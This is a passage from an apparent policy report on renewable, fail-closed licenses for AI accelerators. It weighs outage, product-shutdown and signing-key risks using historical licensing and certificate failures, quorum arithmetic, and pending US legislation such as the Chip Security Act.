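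Ubisoft said that 95% of players had no trouble. In a fuller statement quoted by The Escapist, it said that the servers never went down completely and that anyone already playing could continue. GamesRadar+'s *Ubisoft servers still under attack* reported that the weekend's problems had also kept some players from saving their games, which is hard to reconcile with Ubisoft's account. It also reported that the servers were attacked again after the weekend. Ubisoft maintained that nobody had yet produced a working pirated copy of either game, which would mean that the copy protection was still stopping pirates on the day it locked out paying customers.

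Ubisoft said the attack affected people trying to start a game but not those already playing. Chips with security blocks would behave the same way, since they can't restart without the authority. Running chips with a seven-day reserve would be much harder to disrupt, since attackers would have to block renewals for about 26 times as long as they disrupted Ubisoft. An AI licensing authority would probably attract more capable attackers than a games company does, but it could send licenses by satellite or on a storage device, whereas Ubisoft's players needed a live connection.

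### Expiry dates inside the product

A better server would not have prevented the next three failures, because their causes were in the products or their certificates.

VMware's customers closely resemble the owners of accelerators. Companies use its ESX software in their data centers to run many virtual machines on one physical server. When a server's clock reached midnight on August 12, 2008, the latest version of ESX treated its license as expired, as chief executive Paul Maritz explained in a letter of apology quoted in Enterprise Systems Journal (2008). VMware had released that version, Update 2, only at the end of July, so the failure hit customers who had updated promptly. Under CNAS's proposal to make security updates a condition of license renewal, every accelerator owner would have to install a faulty update like this one.

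Customers couldn't start virtual machines or move them between servers, according to Datamation. Machines already running probably didn't shut down. A user quoted in eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) found that running machines were fine, and the AusCERT security advisory *VMware ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 patch causing error* (2008) mentions only failures to start or move machines. However, eWeek's *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* says that running machines also shut down. Nobody published the number of customers affected. VMware had more than 120,000 customers, but many had not installed the update.

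VMware issued a temporary patch the next day and a full fix on August 14. In the meantime, some customers got their machines working by setting the servers' clocks back to August 10, although VMware warned that this could disrupt databases and mail servers. Staff at a data center that used licensed accelerators would have fewer workarounds. If licenses expired on a calendar date, the chips would have to resist having their clocks set back, because an owner who had been refused a new license could otherwise use this method to keep using an expired one.

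VMware later removed all expiry code of this kind from its maintenance releases. A licensing authority could fix faults in its expiry code but would still need the code.

An expired certificate caused much wider damage at the British mobile operator O2. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to network software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson. Ericsson had written a security certificate permanently into the software, which failed when the certificate expired at 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018.

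O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but finding a working fix took about 12 hours. O2 restored 2G and 3G service by 9:30 p.m. and finished restoring 4G at 3:12 a.m. the next day, almost 23 hours after the failure. It restored service in stages because too many phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network. A licensing authority would face a similar rush after an outage if thousands of stopped chips requested licenses at once.

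The outage affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers, according to Ofcom. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives a figure of 32 million, which may include customers of other companies that use O2's network. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that the fault also affected London's public transport timetable service, some National Health Service trusts and SoftBank customers in Japan. Tech Monitor (2018) estimated that it hit companies in 11 countries.

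Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) links the failure of second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play video from a phone on a television, to a certificate that helped prove they were genuine. The certificate was valid for ten years and expired on March 9, 2025. The devices themselves were sound, but they appeared as "untrusted". If a certificate in the chain behind Nvidia's attestation expired, a whole generation of genuine accelerators could likewise fail the check.

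Google (2025) acknowledged the fault on March 10 and told owners not to factory-reset their devices. The warning came too late for many people, and some complained that Google's own troubleshooting advice had been to reset them. On March 13, Google began sending out a repair that only devices connected to the internet could receive, and on March 17 it announced that it had fixed the problem. People who had reset their devices also needed a new version of Google's phone app, which reached all users on March 20, 11 days after the certificate expired. Google didn't say how many devices had failed.

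Resetting the Chromecast was reasonable but made the problem worse. A technician may likewise try restarting a malfunctioning accelerator first, which would forfeit licensed computing in both of Petrie's designs.

### Which licensing safeguards would have helped

The table applies safeguards from the published licensing designs and from Nvidia's existing license servers to the six failures.

| Failure | Would have helped | Would not have helped |
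|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: wrong refusals for about 20 hours | A reserve of several days | Backup servers running the same faulty code |
| Apple: a server that didn't reply | Stored licenses that the device checks itself | Asking for permission at every start |
| Ubisoft: an attack lasting six and a half hours | Stored licenses, or delivery by satellite or by hand | An allowance that disappears at a restart |
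| VMware: an expiry date left in the code | A meter that counts clock cycles instead of dates | Any number of spare licenses |
| Ericsson and O2: an expired certificate in the software | Firmware that the supplier can correct quickly | A reserve, or several governments able to sign |
| Google: an expired certificate for proving identity | A reserve of more than 11 days | Backup servers relying on the same certificate |

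A reserve works well against server failures. The longest of the three failures lasted about 20 hours, so a seven-day reserve would have kept every running chip working, with more than six days left.

A reserve of spare licenses doesn't help if the fault is in the device that checks them. If firmware wrongly treats every license as expired, it will reject the spares too, and rollback protection may prevent a return to older firmware.

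The Chromecast case falls between these two. If an expired certificate blocked attestation, and the authority required attestation to renew licenses, chips would keep working until their reserves ran out. With weekly licenses and a seven-day reserve, about 14% of chips would have stopped by the eighth day, when Google announced its fix, and about 57% by the eleventh.

### How far the comparison holds

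Most of Ubisoft's locked-out players lost an evening's entertainment. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with no reserve would lose $4 million of computing in an outage as long as Microsoft's. People also tolerate failures in a game that they would not accept in a hospital's image analysis. Companies that sell games can therefore take risks with availability that an AI licensing authority could not.

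Like data centers, and unlike ordinary Chromecast owners, O2 had technical staff, spare equipment and contracts with its suppliers, but these did not prevent its outage. Ericsson had never told O2 about the certificate built into its software, and O2's tests were not designed to find one. Ofcom found that O2 had tested the software properly and had clear lines of responsibility. It concluded that further precautions against this fault would not have been technically or commercially feasible, and that O2 had not breached its legal duties. Ofcom now asks operators how they manage certificate expiry.

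O2's contract was more useful for seeking compensation after the outage than for restoring service during it. The company planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson, according to ITPro. An accelerator owner might have a similar claim against a chipmaker, but a claim against a government authority could be harder to win, and neither claim would restart the chips.

A shared authority would also weaken the protection that customers get from having several suppliers. If a hospital could switch between three cloud companies, each down 0.1% of the time independently of the others, all three would be down together for about 0.03 seconds a year. If all three also depended on one licensing authority, and its faults stopped their chips 0.01% of the time, a tenth of each company's own downtime, the hospital would have no working supplier for about 53 minutes a year.

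In the Ericsson failure, operators in different countries, with separate networks and staff, lost service on the same day because they had bought the same software. AI companies already share a risk of this kind because many of them use Nvidia's chips and drivers, and licensing would add another.

### Services that closed for good

Around 2008, several online music stores stopped selling songs with digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that limit copying. Customers who had bought locked songs still needed a license key from the store for each computer they played them on.

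Microsoft's MSN Music told customers that it would stop providing keys on August 31, 2008, according to the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008). Keys already issued would not expire (Streaming Media, *When DRM Key Servers Vanish Where Do Users Turn*, 2008), so songs would keep playing on computers that had them, but not on any new computer a customer bought. After protests, Microsoft promised to keep providing keys until at least the end of 2011 (Streaming Media, 2008).

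Yahoo planned to stop issuing keys on October 1, 2008, according to EFF. A week after telling its customers about the plan, it offered them coupons for unlocked copies from another store and said it might give refunds, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. Walmart gave less than two weeks' warning that it would shut down its own system. EFF demanded a public apology and either refunds or unlocked replacements. Walmart then decided to keep its servers running, according to a note added to Streaming Media's *October Surprises* (2008).

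Ubisoft's racing game *The Crew* had no offline version. Ubisoft stopped selling it in December 2023 and shut down its servers on March 31, 2024, which made the game unplayable for everyone who had bought it, as Marchandon reported for Reuters. On March 31, 2026, the French consumer association UFC-Que Choisir announced a lawsuit asking a court to strike out contract terms that let publishers close games without warning or recourse, according to PC Gamer's *France's 'leading consumer association,' backed by Stop Killing Games, sues Ubisoft*.

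American buyers have also sued Ubisoft, alleging that it led them to believe they were buying the game rather than limited permission to use it. Ubisoft denies this but agreed to a settlement. The court notice in *Cassell, et al. v. Ubisoft, Inc* (Superior Court of California) describes a $2 million fund that would pay each claimant $7 in cash or $15 in store credit. The court scheduled a hearing for November 13, 2026, to decide whether to approve the settlement.

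Lawmakers have been slow to require more. A petition asking the European Union to make publishers keep games playable collected 1,294,188 verified signatures (TechSpot, *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures*). In June 2026, the European Commission said it could not propose such a requirement at this stage, partly because of publishers' intellectual property rights (*Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*, 2026). It promised talks on an industry code of conduct instead and noted that buyers may be entitled to a proportionate refund.

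The California Legislature's *Protect Our Games Act* would require a company that closes a game's servers to provide a refund, a patch or a version of the game that works without them. The bill passed the state Assembly 43 to 16 but failed in a Senate committee on June 29, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026). The committee agreed to let the bill's supporters try again.

Most of these remedies would conflict with the purpose of chip licensing. Unlocking a song or letting a game run offline gives buyers what they paid for and at worst leads to some illegal copying, but the licensing scheme exists to prevent unlocked accelerators. A refund would fit better because it compensates the owner without unlocking the chip, but it wouldn't restore a laboratory's computing capacity.

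### What happens to chips if the authority is dissolved

A licensing authority could also close if a legislature repealed the law behind it, a treaty collapsed, or a chipmaker that signed the licenses went bankrupt. MSN Music's existing keys would have kept working after the store stopped issuing new ones, but chip licenses expire. With weekly licenses and a seven-day reserve, chips would stop one to two weeks after the last signature, which is about as much time as Walmart gave its music customers.

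With Petrie's firmware design, a licensing authority that planned its closure could leave lawful owners with working chips. Before closing, it could sign licenses large enough to last the rest of each chip's life. It could limit these to owners in good standing, but nobody could stop the chips afterwards. Alternatively, the chipmaker could release firmware without the license check if it was still in business, but that would also unlock any stolen or smuggled chip whose holder could install the firmware.

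Security blocks would be much harder to release from their licensing requirement. One very large license would not free a chip permanently, because the allowance disappears at the next restart. The manufacturer has also built the authority's public key permanently into the circuits, so new firmware can't replace it. Someone would have to hold the signing key and answer license requests for as long as the chips remained in use.

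In an international scheme, the number of governments required to sign would determine how easily chips could keep running after the agreement ended. If one government's signature is enough, chips can keep working after all the others have left. If every government must sign, the first to leave could stop every chip in the scheme, including those in countries that wanted to continue.

Owners of abandoned products sometimes restore them without the company's help. Since 2015, the United States has allowed people to bypass the locks on certain copyrighted works whose authentication servers have closed permanently, according to the California Legislature. In 2025, hobbyists got *The Crew* running again, about a year after Ubisoft shut it down. Owners of abandoned accelerators could hardly count on doing the same, because a lock strong enough to resist a hostile government's laboratory would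 also stop a university from reviving chips it lawfully owned.

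## Signing keys: theft, loss and replacement

An authority can't license any chip without its signing key. Anyone who copies the key can write licenses that every chip accepts, so the authority loses control of licensing. If a fire or a saboteur destroys the last copy, nobody can write licenses, and lawful users lose the use of their chips.

### What a thief or a saboteur could do

Theft of a signing key is harder to notice than its loss. Petrie notes that a thief could generate unlimited valid licenses and bypass the off-switch completely. Lawful chips would keep working as before, and a smuggler with forged licenses would have no reason to contact the authority again. The authority might therefore learn of the theft only when inspectors found chips running that should have stopped months earlier.

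The destruction of a key becomes obvious within days, because no new licenses arrive and chips stop as their allowances run out. The same happens when a server fails, but staff cannot recreate a destroyed key the way they can repair a server. Petrie's 2025 paper says that destroying all the keys would disable the chips permanently. At an illustrative $30,000 each, a million disabled chips would be $30 billion of undamaged but unusable hardware.

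The chipmaker has its own key for signing firmware. A thief with that key could make altered firmware look genuine, including firmware without the license check. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal the key, because an employee of the chipmaker could add a hidden weakness to the firmware or produce a modified version. An attacker could also use the key to sign firmware that halts lawful users' chips, and secure boot would accept it. Owners would be more likely to install this firmware if the licensing rules required them to accept every update.

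If a chipmaker loses its firmware key, chips keep working at first, but the chipmaker can no longer correct faults. If chips had to install an update every three months, as in one version of the FlexHEG design, they would stop working once three months passed without one. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to a permanently approved firmware version with a few basic rules, such as a limit on the number of chips that can work together, so that governments can't use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules. This would also keep chips usable if the update keys were lost, though not for large training runs.

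### Why a key is hard to replace

Petrie's security blocks have the authority's public key built into the circuit. Petrie rejected writing the key onto each chip after manufacture because someone could then write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. Building the key in prevents this, but it also means that nobody can change the key later.

Someone who steals the matching signing key can license their own chips without the authority. If the authority keeps signing with that key, lawful chips keep running, but so do the thief's. If it stops signing, only the lawful chips halt.

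The signing key is easier to replace in the firmware design, because the authority's public key is part of the firmware and the chipmaker can release a version containing a new one. When the owner installs it, the chip raises its minimum version number, which prevents a return to the old key. The chip then rejects forged licenses signed with the old key, but it also rejects the owner's reserve of genuine ones, so it stays off until it gets a license signed with the new key. Chips that haven't been updated reject licenses signed with the new key.

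The authority could reduce the damage by signing licenses with both the stolen key and the new one for a few months, which would give the thief no new capability. A smuggler will not install the update, so chips already in the wrong hands can run on forged licenses until they break or become obsolete. A new key therefore mainly protects chips that are still under their owners' control or not yet sold.

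Whoever signs firmware can therefore replace the licensing key, so the chipmaker can act as a backup for the authority. The chipmaker's own key is harder to replace, because a chip has to check firmware before running it and must therefore keep the public key for that check outside the firmware. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists "key revocation" among the functions of the component that checks the GPU's firmware. Petrie also says public documentation on the security features of AI chips is quite limited.

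Replacing a signing key can be slow even when nobody has stolen it, as happened with the internet's naming system. The system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and a security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check digital signatures on the answers. Those signatures trace back to one root key, managed by the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Every program that checks them needs its own copy of the root public key, or a short number computed from it, as CircleID's *A closer look at postponing of root zone KSK rollover decision* (2017) explains. ICANN planned its first replacement for October 11, 2017, and postponed it two weeks beforehand. A program that had only the old key would have rejected genuine answers signed under the new one. ICANN could wait because the old key was still safe. A licensing authority whose key had been stolen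 would have to choose between more months of forged licenses and a hurried replacement that stopped lawful chips from working.

### How a revocation reaches honest users

Browser makers faced that choice in 2011, after an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. The intruder created the first false certificate on July 10, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Someone used a false certificate for google.com to redirect Google users in Iran to fake sites, and the attack reached 298,140 internet addresses.

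Investigators of the 2011 DigiNotar breach counted 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had deleted the log files. According to *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, this is why every certificate the company had issued was blacklisted, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government, which ran a digital identity system on DigiNotar's certificates, seized control of the company and warned residents that they could no longer trust the system, as Dark Reading reported in *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

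A licensing authority without a reliable record of what an intruder had signed would be in the same position. It couldn't cancel the forged licenses one by one, so it would have to abandon the key, which would also invalidate every legitimate license signed with it. DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates from a competitor that browsers already trusted, but the owner of an accelerator that trusts only one authority couldn't use a license from another.

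### Guarding against theft and loss together

Petrie's 2025 paper proposes keeping the keys in certified hardware security modules (HSMs), behind strong physical access controls. An HSM stores a key and signs with it internally, so the key never has to leave. The strictest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such equipment, covers enclosures that respond to tampering. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that IBM and the company Private Machines sold devices certified at that level. A module that erases its key when it detects an intrusion can also erase it after a false alarm, so an authority that relied on a single module would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of loss.

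A hardware security module (HSM) has to sign what its connected computers send it. At the certificate authority DigiNotar, an intruder compromised every server that managed certificates, including one used for government certificates, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. An intruder with that much control can obtain signatures without copying any key.

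Licensing makes this danger worse because the key would be in constant use. An authority can lock a rarely used key in a safe and disconnect the equipment around it, but not if the key has to sign 23,000 licenses a second for a million chips with security blocks. It could, however, prepare firmware licenses in batches on a disconnected machine.

Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in distant places to guard against destruction of the key. Each extra backup makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose that each copy has an independent 1% chance a year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen. With three copies, the chance of losing them all in the same year is one in a million, but the chance that at least one is stolen is about 3%. Encryption helps because a stolen backup is useless without the password or key that unlocks it, but the authority must then protect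 that secret from theft and loss too.

Petrie would also use different signing keys for different batches of chips. If an authority divided a million chips equally among ten keys, the theft of one key would expose 100,000 chips, and the destruction of one would stop 100,000. The authority would have more keys to protect, and separating them would help little if all ten were kept in the same building.

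Chips would also have to reject licenses signed with another batch's key. Microsoft's systems failed to enforce a similar restriction in 2023. The hacking group Storm-0558, which SC Media describes as linked to China's Ministry of State Security, obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to enter more than 500 mailboxes at 22 organizations. The mailboxes included those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's consumer account system, but it also opened business accounts, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*.

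Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the US State Department, which noticed on June 15, 2023 that someone was reading its mail. After a seven-month review, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft". A licensing authority would be less likely to get such a warning, because forged licenses on a smuggler's chips leave no trace on anyone else's chips.

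### The arithmetic of a quorum

To avoid depending on one key, Petrie suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to issue a valid license. The 2024 paper gives the example of requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. If any k of n key holders must sign, a thief needs k keys, and licenses can still be issued when up to n − k holders are away or have lost their keys.

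Suppose there are five holders and each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. A three-of-five quorum fails when three, four or all five are unavailable at once. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A five-of-five rule fails whenever anyone is missing:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

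The table gives the results for every possible quorum of five.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Holders who can block signing | Share of time signing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

Any n − k + 1 holders can block signing, whether they refuse, go offline or lose their keys, so the second and third columns add up to n + 1, or six in this example. Requiring one more signature forces a thief to steal one more key but lets a saboteur block signing by destroying one fewer. Changing k alone can't improve both numbers, but adding holders can, as in going from two of three to three of five. Each new holder, however, is another organization that has to guard a key for years.

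Signing would be unavailable for about ten hours a year (0.12%) under the three-of-five rule and about 83 days (23%) under the five-of-five rule. The effect on the chips depends on how long each outage lasts. If holders go offline for a few hours at a time, a seven-day reserve covers nearly all of the lost time, even under the five-of-five rule. But a holder who is offline for 5% of the year could be away for about 18 days in a row, perhaps because of a strike or a change of government. Under the five-of-five rule, that absence would stop every chip with weekly licenses and a seven-day reserve. Under the three-of-five rule, it would stop none unless two other holders were away for much of the same period.

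The same calculation applies to permanent losses. If each holder has a 1% chance a year of losing its key for good, the chance over five years is just under 5%. The chance that every chip would stop permanently within those five years would be about 22% if the security blocks required all five signatures, and about 0.11% if they required any three.

Petrie and colleagues describe a way to repair a weakened quorum in the FlexHEG design. Each update needs approval from k of n parties, and an update can change both the list of parties and the number of votes required. If approval takes three of five key holders and one loses its key, three of the other four can appoint a replacement. They must do so before three keys are lost, because the two remaining holders could not approve an update. A quorum can also approve a faulty firmware update by mistake, and Petrie and colleagues leave open how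 chips could recover from one without weakening security.

These percentages assume that the holders fail independently, which is the weakest part of the calculation. If there were also a 1% chance that a shared problem, such as a fault in software they all used, would disable all five, the three-of-five quorum would fail 1.1% of the time instead of 0.12%. The shared problem would then cause about nine tenths of all failures, so adding more holders of the same kind would hardly help.

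If a chip checks each signature separately, a three-of-five quorum also triples the signing load, from 23,000 signatures a second to 69,000. Ansari rates the similar proposal for jointly approved training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled way to manage the keys.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The DNSSEC root key is already under strict shared control. Several times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in a secure building, take the equipment out of two safes and use the root key to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. According to Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), the ceremony lasts a few hours, and everyone present checks each step.

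On February 11, 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that one safe would not open because part of its lock was stuck. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the fault did not threaten the material inside. Some participants had already flown in. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). On February 15, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, just over three days late.

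The delay was harmless because ICANN usually prepares its keys a quarter ahead, according to Domain Incite. ICANN could also have moved the ceremony to a complete second facility in Virginia (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). Chips with a seven-day reserve would also have kept running through a three-day delay. If the chips had weekly licenses and no reserve, about 45% of them would have stopped.

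By April 2020, the pandemic had made it nearly impossible for the volunteers to travel to the next ceremony. Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN therefore had four volunteers send in the keys to their safe deposit boxes and had staff stand in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The ceremony also covered nine months instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place.

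Both changes kept the internet's names working, but both would have drawbacks for a licensing authority. When staff act for the outside key holders, fewer independent people can stop an insider from forging a signature. Signing for nine months instead of three is a sensible precaution for internet names, but nine months of chip licenses would give a smuggler nine months of computing. The precaution also wouldn't work with security blocks, which can't use licenses signed in advance.

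### When the algorithm weakens

A forger doesn't need to steal a signing key if they can compute it from the public key. Petrie's main security block uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which is safe only while that computation is impractical. A large enough quantum computer could do it, so Petrie recommends a mixture of blocks, some with methods designed to resist quantum computers and some with no public-key cryptography.

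Using different signature algorithms for different blocks on a chip has an advantage over replacing a key. The chip needs all of its blocks to work, so someone who breaks one algorithm can authorize only some of them and still can't run the chip. Lawful chips keep working because the authority can sign for every type of block and doesn't need to revoke anything. However, the authority has to keep a working key for each algorithm, and losing any one key stops the chip.

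One of Petrie's alternatives gives each block a 256-bit secret that the authority also stores. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authority would hold ten billion secrets, or about 320 gigabytes. That much data is easy to store, but the authority would have to guard and back up the whole collection as carefully as a signing key.

Some cryptography may weaken before quantum computers arrive. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, and they don't affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The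 statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether they include ECDSA. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers can have other weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK. The attack affected no production systems. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), it recovers keys within a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. A chip designer who had built HAWK into a circuit because it seemed safe could not have removed it afterwards.

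On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to build systems whose algorithms can be replaced (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Firmware that checks licenses could switch to a new algorithm through an update, provided that the chip's own check on firmware was still sound. Ansari notes that the only remedy for cryptography built into hardware is to replace the hardware. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, for CNAS, that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.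 Replacement chips could face similar delays.

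## What governments and chipmakers have adopted

As of December 5, 2026, government use of fail-closed licensing is still a proposal. No public law requires AI accelerators to hold a renewable license to keep working, and no chipmaker is known to sell accelerators with such a lock for governance. Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses can cut off computing when they lapse, but Nvidia uses them to collect payment.

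The rules in force apply to companies, so a company that breaks export rules risks penalties, but its chips keep running. Export controls limit who can buy an advanced accelerator, and on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a further rule on remote access. The department argued that customers could otherwise get around the controls by renting computing from data centers in third countries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

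### What the Chip Security Act would require

The measure closest to adoption is the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The original text, published by Huizenga's office, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered.

A later version is looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it on June 28 as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. Any of these could qualify:

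- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill uses "attestations" to mean a company's statements about its stock, not the signed reports that a chip produces in remote attestation. If Commerce accepted audits or these statements, an exporter could comply without adding anything to the chip. The bill also doesn't require Commerce to demand a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

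If a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, Commerce could require companies to tell BIS, after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A data center with a broken network connection might have to answer questions, but its accelerators would keep working.

The requirement covers only chips outside the United States that are designed or marketed for data centers. Its wording has also softened. The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only as far as Commerce's recommendations to Congress support it.

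### Whether any clause amounts to licensing

The bill's closest provision to licensing orders studies of stronger mechanisms. Commerce would have to examine ways to stop tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. A license that lapses would fit that description. Each study would have to cover the method's reliability, its effect on chip performance, the new security weaknesses it might introduce, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The required topics don't specifically include lawful users whose chips stop by mistake.

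Commerce could then require the stronger mechanisms, but would not have to. The June text sets these limits:

| Latest date after the bill becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Final rules and the basic requirement |
| 2 years | First study of stronger mechanisms, repeated in each of the next three years |
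| 4 years | Commerce can require mechanisms from the first study |
| 7 years | Commerce can require mechanisms from the last study |

If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2030 to act on the first study and until December 2033 to act on the last. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, thinks even the one-year deadline is far too long.

Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device work only within a set area. A license check that halts an accelerator would hinder its functions, so the bill does not require one.

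The clause limits what the bill orders Commerce to do, but it is not quite a ban, because the bill separately leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. A future Commerce secretary might argue that the power to require stronger mechanisms extends to licensing. A chipmaker would probably answer that Congress named kill switches in order to rule them out, and a court might have to decide.

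### The bill's path through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, neither of which suggests much opposition.

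In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the NDAA, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

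Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the package needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. The combined bill was due out within days.

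The other two bills in the package also concern sales and access, and as Faisal describes them, neither would put a license check on an accelerator. The AI Overwatch Act would stop chipmakers from selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or chips of similar power, to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers, and would give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

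Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the package has a good chance of becoming law. But Congress can still remove a measure late in the process. Faisal recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill.

### Foster's plan for operating licenses

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, has come closest in Congress to proposing hardware licensing. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, covers only tracking.

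Foster has now returned to the second part. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he promised a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would need a valid license before it could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster hasn't published a text, so the details that matter most to lawful users are unknown. If a chip checked its license only at startup, a running cluster could keep working through a long outage at the authority, but a restart during the outage would stop it. If the license also lapsed during use, the cluster could run only until its reserve ran out.

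### The dispute over tracking

The chip industry objected even to tracking. On March 3, 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It also warned that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven" features into law could damage global trust in American chips.

According to Bot Mutiny, Foster gave a different account of what the industry believes, saying that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions about tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, so the only source for the account is one lawmaker who supports the bill. It is still plausible, because the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based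 location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on the H100.

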